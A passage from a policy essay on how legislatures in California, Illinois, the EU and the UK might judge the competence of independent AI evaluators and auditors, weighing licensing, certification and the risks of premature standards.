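Revoking a licence would be harder for a lack of expertise than for a conflict of interest. If an evaluator negotiated for a job with the company it was assessing, the state could use the emails as evidence. To show a lack of expertise, the state would have to prove that a competent evaluator would have done the work differently. It could probably prove this if an IVO had adjusted its prompts on the questions it used for the final score, because evaluators agree that this inflates the result. It would have a weak case against an IVO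 that spent ten days on elicitation when other evaluators would have spent thirty.

Officials might tolerate mediocre work from IVOs if only a few hold licences. OpenAI chose four organisations for its first embedded assessments. If a similar number held licences and the law required every large developer to use one, revoking a single licence could remove a quarter of the state's evaluators.

### Illinois, the EU and the UK

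Unlike California, Illinois has made audits a legal duty. SB 315 requires the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, by an auditor with demonstrated competence. As the Korea Times piece noted, no board exists to establish that competence. The developer will probably be the first to judge it, when hiring an auditor, and a court or the state's attorney general may consider it only if something goes wrong.

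Illinois requires developers to hire a competent auditor but hasn't set up a way to recognise one. California will publish criteria for competent organisations, though it doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois could accept California's IVO designation as evidence of competence, and developers would have good reason to ask for that, but California would have judged those firms by criteria written for its own purposes.

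California's legislators had considered a duty like Illinois's. A July 2025 draft of the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the audits would not begin until 2030, to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Illinois gave the industry about a year and a half. The final version of SB 53 did not include the audit requirement.

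Companies can sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate the models that pose the greatest risks. Of the five measures, the code has the most specific wording on competence. An external evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk being evaluated, and skill and experience in evaluating models. A virologist who has never tested a model and a model tester who knows no virology could qualify as a team, but neither would qualify alone.

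The code also lets a company go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it searches early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and finds none. The company must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic, but it gives a company that would rather avoid outside tests a reason to set the standard so high that every applicant fails, whereas a high standard for an ordinary licence protects the public. EU officials can question the company's reasons, but they have no agreed list of qualifications to compare with the company's.

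The UK government came closest to planning a professional exam. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting the firms that provide assurance. It saw professional certification as the most promising option but did not launch a scheme. Instead, it planned to form a consortium that would start with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills and competencies framework, which certification could later build on.

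This order of work is cautious and resembles what exam developers do, since a skills framework can supply the first draft of a job analysis survey. But a framework can be very general. Everyone could agree on a sensible entry such as "Can evaluate the robustness of an AI system", but examiners would still have to decide which evaluation is good enough.

### Whether a profession can come before its knowledge

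The UK plans to agree on the skills before creating the credential, whereas Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would start with the profession. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), she proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, work together on technical standards, and police their own profession. Licensed engineers would owe a duty to the public, much as doctors do, and could refuse an employer's instruction to cut corners. They would also have a strong reason to write down what good practice is, because they would need that to discipline colleagues for bad practice. IAPP's case for professionalising AI governance early is a milder version of this argument.

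A bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require licensed private organisations to verify the most powerful AI models. Some of its supporters treat the gaps in AI safety knowledge as a reason to license such organisations. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains why the government shouldn't simply run the tests itself: "Because the tests don't exist yet." Anthropic made a related argument in 2024, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. The company thought it wasn't obvious which standards would be effective, and that the way to find out was to prototype a testing regime and generate evidence. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests by a "qualified third party". According to the committee, Anthropic's accompanying proposal covers independence,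 access and confidentiality in detail but doesn't define "qualified".

The ACM took the opposite view of software engineering in 1999, calling licensing premature. In AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, has raised some of the same concerns. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that CDT's September 2026 paper warns about capture, in which companies gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them, and "regulatory moats", which keep out competitors. Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, doesn't oppose outside tests, but she argues that testers can't change how companies behave without other tools to back them up.

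Her colleague Matt O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to meet a legal requirement. CDT's guidelines list a wide range of expertise that a proper evaluation may need, including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. If evaluations do need this range, a law that fixes one list of qualifications early could easily exclude people with relevant expertise.

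The new laws give the profession-first side some support. Much of the knowledge in frontier evaluation comes from working with models and records that only the developer has, and outsiders rarely get access to them unless the company agrees. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. Legally required annual audits would give many more people this experience. California will also publish auditors' operating procedures on its registry, and IVOs must send the state a yearly summary of their standards and methods. A researcher could compare these documents to find which practices most auditors share, which would be a decent start on a job analysis. However, auditors may remove trade secrets, which may include the most useful details.

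Showing that auditors share methods is still weaker than showing that the methods work, and evidence from audits will accumulate slowly. Suppose ten developers are audited every year, five by each of two methods, and the chance of a serious incident after an audit is 20 percent with one method and 10 percent with the other. After five years, each method will have been used 25 times. If the incidents are independent, there is about a 21 percent chance that the better method will have at least as many incidents as the worse one. Real incidents would also differ in severity, and both methods would have changed several times in five years. A profession could therefore settle on common methods long before anyone could tell whether they prevent harm.

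Sharma's proposal also depends on individual engineers owing a duty to the public and risking their own licences, which none of these laws requires. California's registry and IVO designation, and the licences in the November report, apply mainly to firms that check other companies' systems. Employees of an auditing firm have some protection when they report the firm's misconduct to the state, but these laws give engineers at AI companies no professional standing that would help them refuse to release a model. If AI auditing develops a body of knowledge, it may not be the one that the people who build the models need.

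Little in the text of SB 813 would freeze weak methods in place. It prescribes no benchmark, lets applicants propose their own, and requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. The greater danger is that auditors will adopt whatever standards already exist. AB 1405 requires audits to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones are available, and SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. The best-known candidates are management system standards and accounting rules, which concern processes and evidence, so an evaluator with a better way to detect deception in a model would have no recognised standard to cite.

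Lawsuits could add to this pressure, as Kaner feared they would in software. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, though not conclusive. Mondaq notes that an audit can therefore help a company reduce its liability. A cautious company would choose an auditor who uses one of the identified standards over an auditor with a new method, even if the new method finds more faults. The law reduces this pressure by stating that failure to follow a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable. A 2025 version of the bill was much riskier because it would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved organisation had certified its model.

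CDT's warning about moats applies to some of these schemes more than others. Registration in California should be cheap, because the fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. A new evaluation lab doesn't need a certificate to register, but the accountants' exemption favours an established profession. A compulsory IVO licence would be a higher barrier, particularly if the agency based its criteria on the methods of the first few applicants. People who create a new credential often choose people like themselves, and the companies that compete on AI models will also be in the working groups.

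*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies but delay leaves society exposed to serious risks. It presents SB 53 as a partial solution, because the law requires companies to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. The 2025 plan to delay audits until 2030 would have given auditors more time to learn to assess frontier models, but few can learn this without access to the models.

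How much a legislature needs to know before it passes a law depends on how the law will use that knowledge. A legislature that requires developers to admit outside evaluators and disclose their findings needs only a rough idea of who is suitable, and it can correct a poor choice the following year. If it bars people from the work for failing an exam, it needs exam answers that it can defend to each of them. The Illinois law requires audits but sets no exam for auditors, and California's two laws require neither audits nor an exam. A licence that California could revoke for lack of expertise would need firmer answers, though a panel could judge an organisation on its past evaluations without a multiple-choice exam. The agency will have to decide by May 2027 how much of this evidence to ask for.
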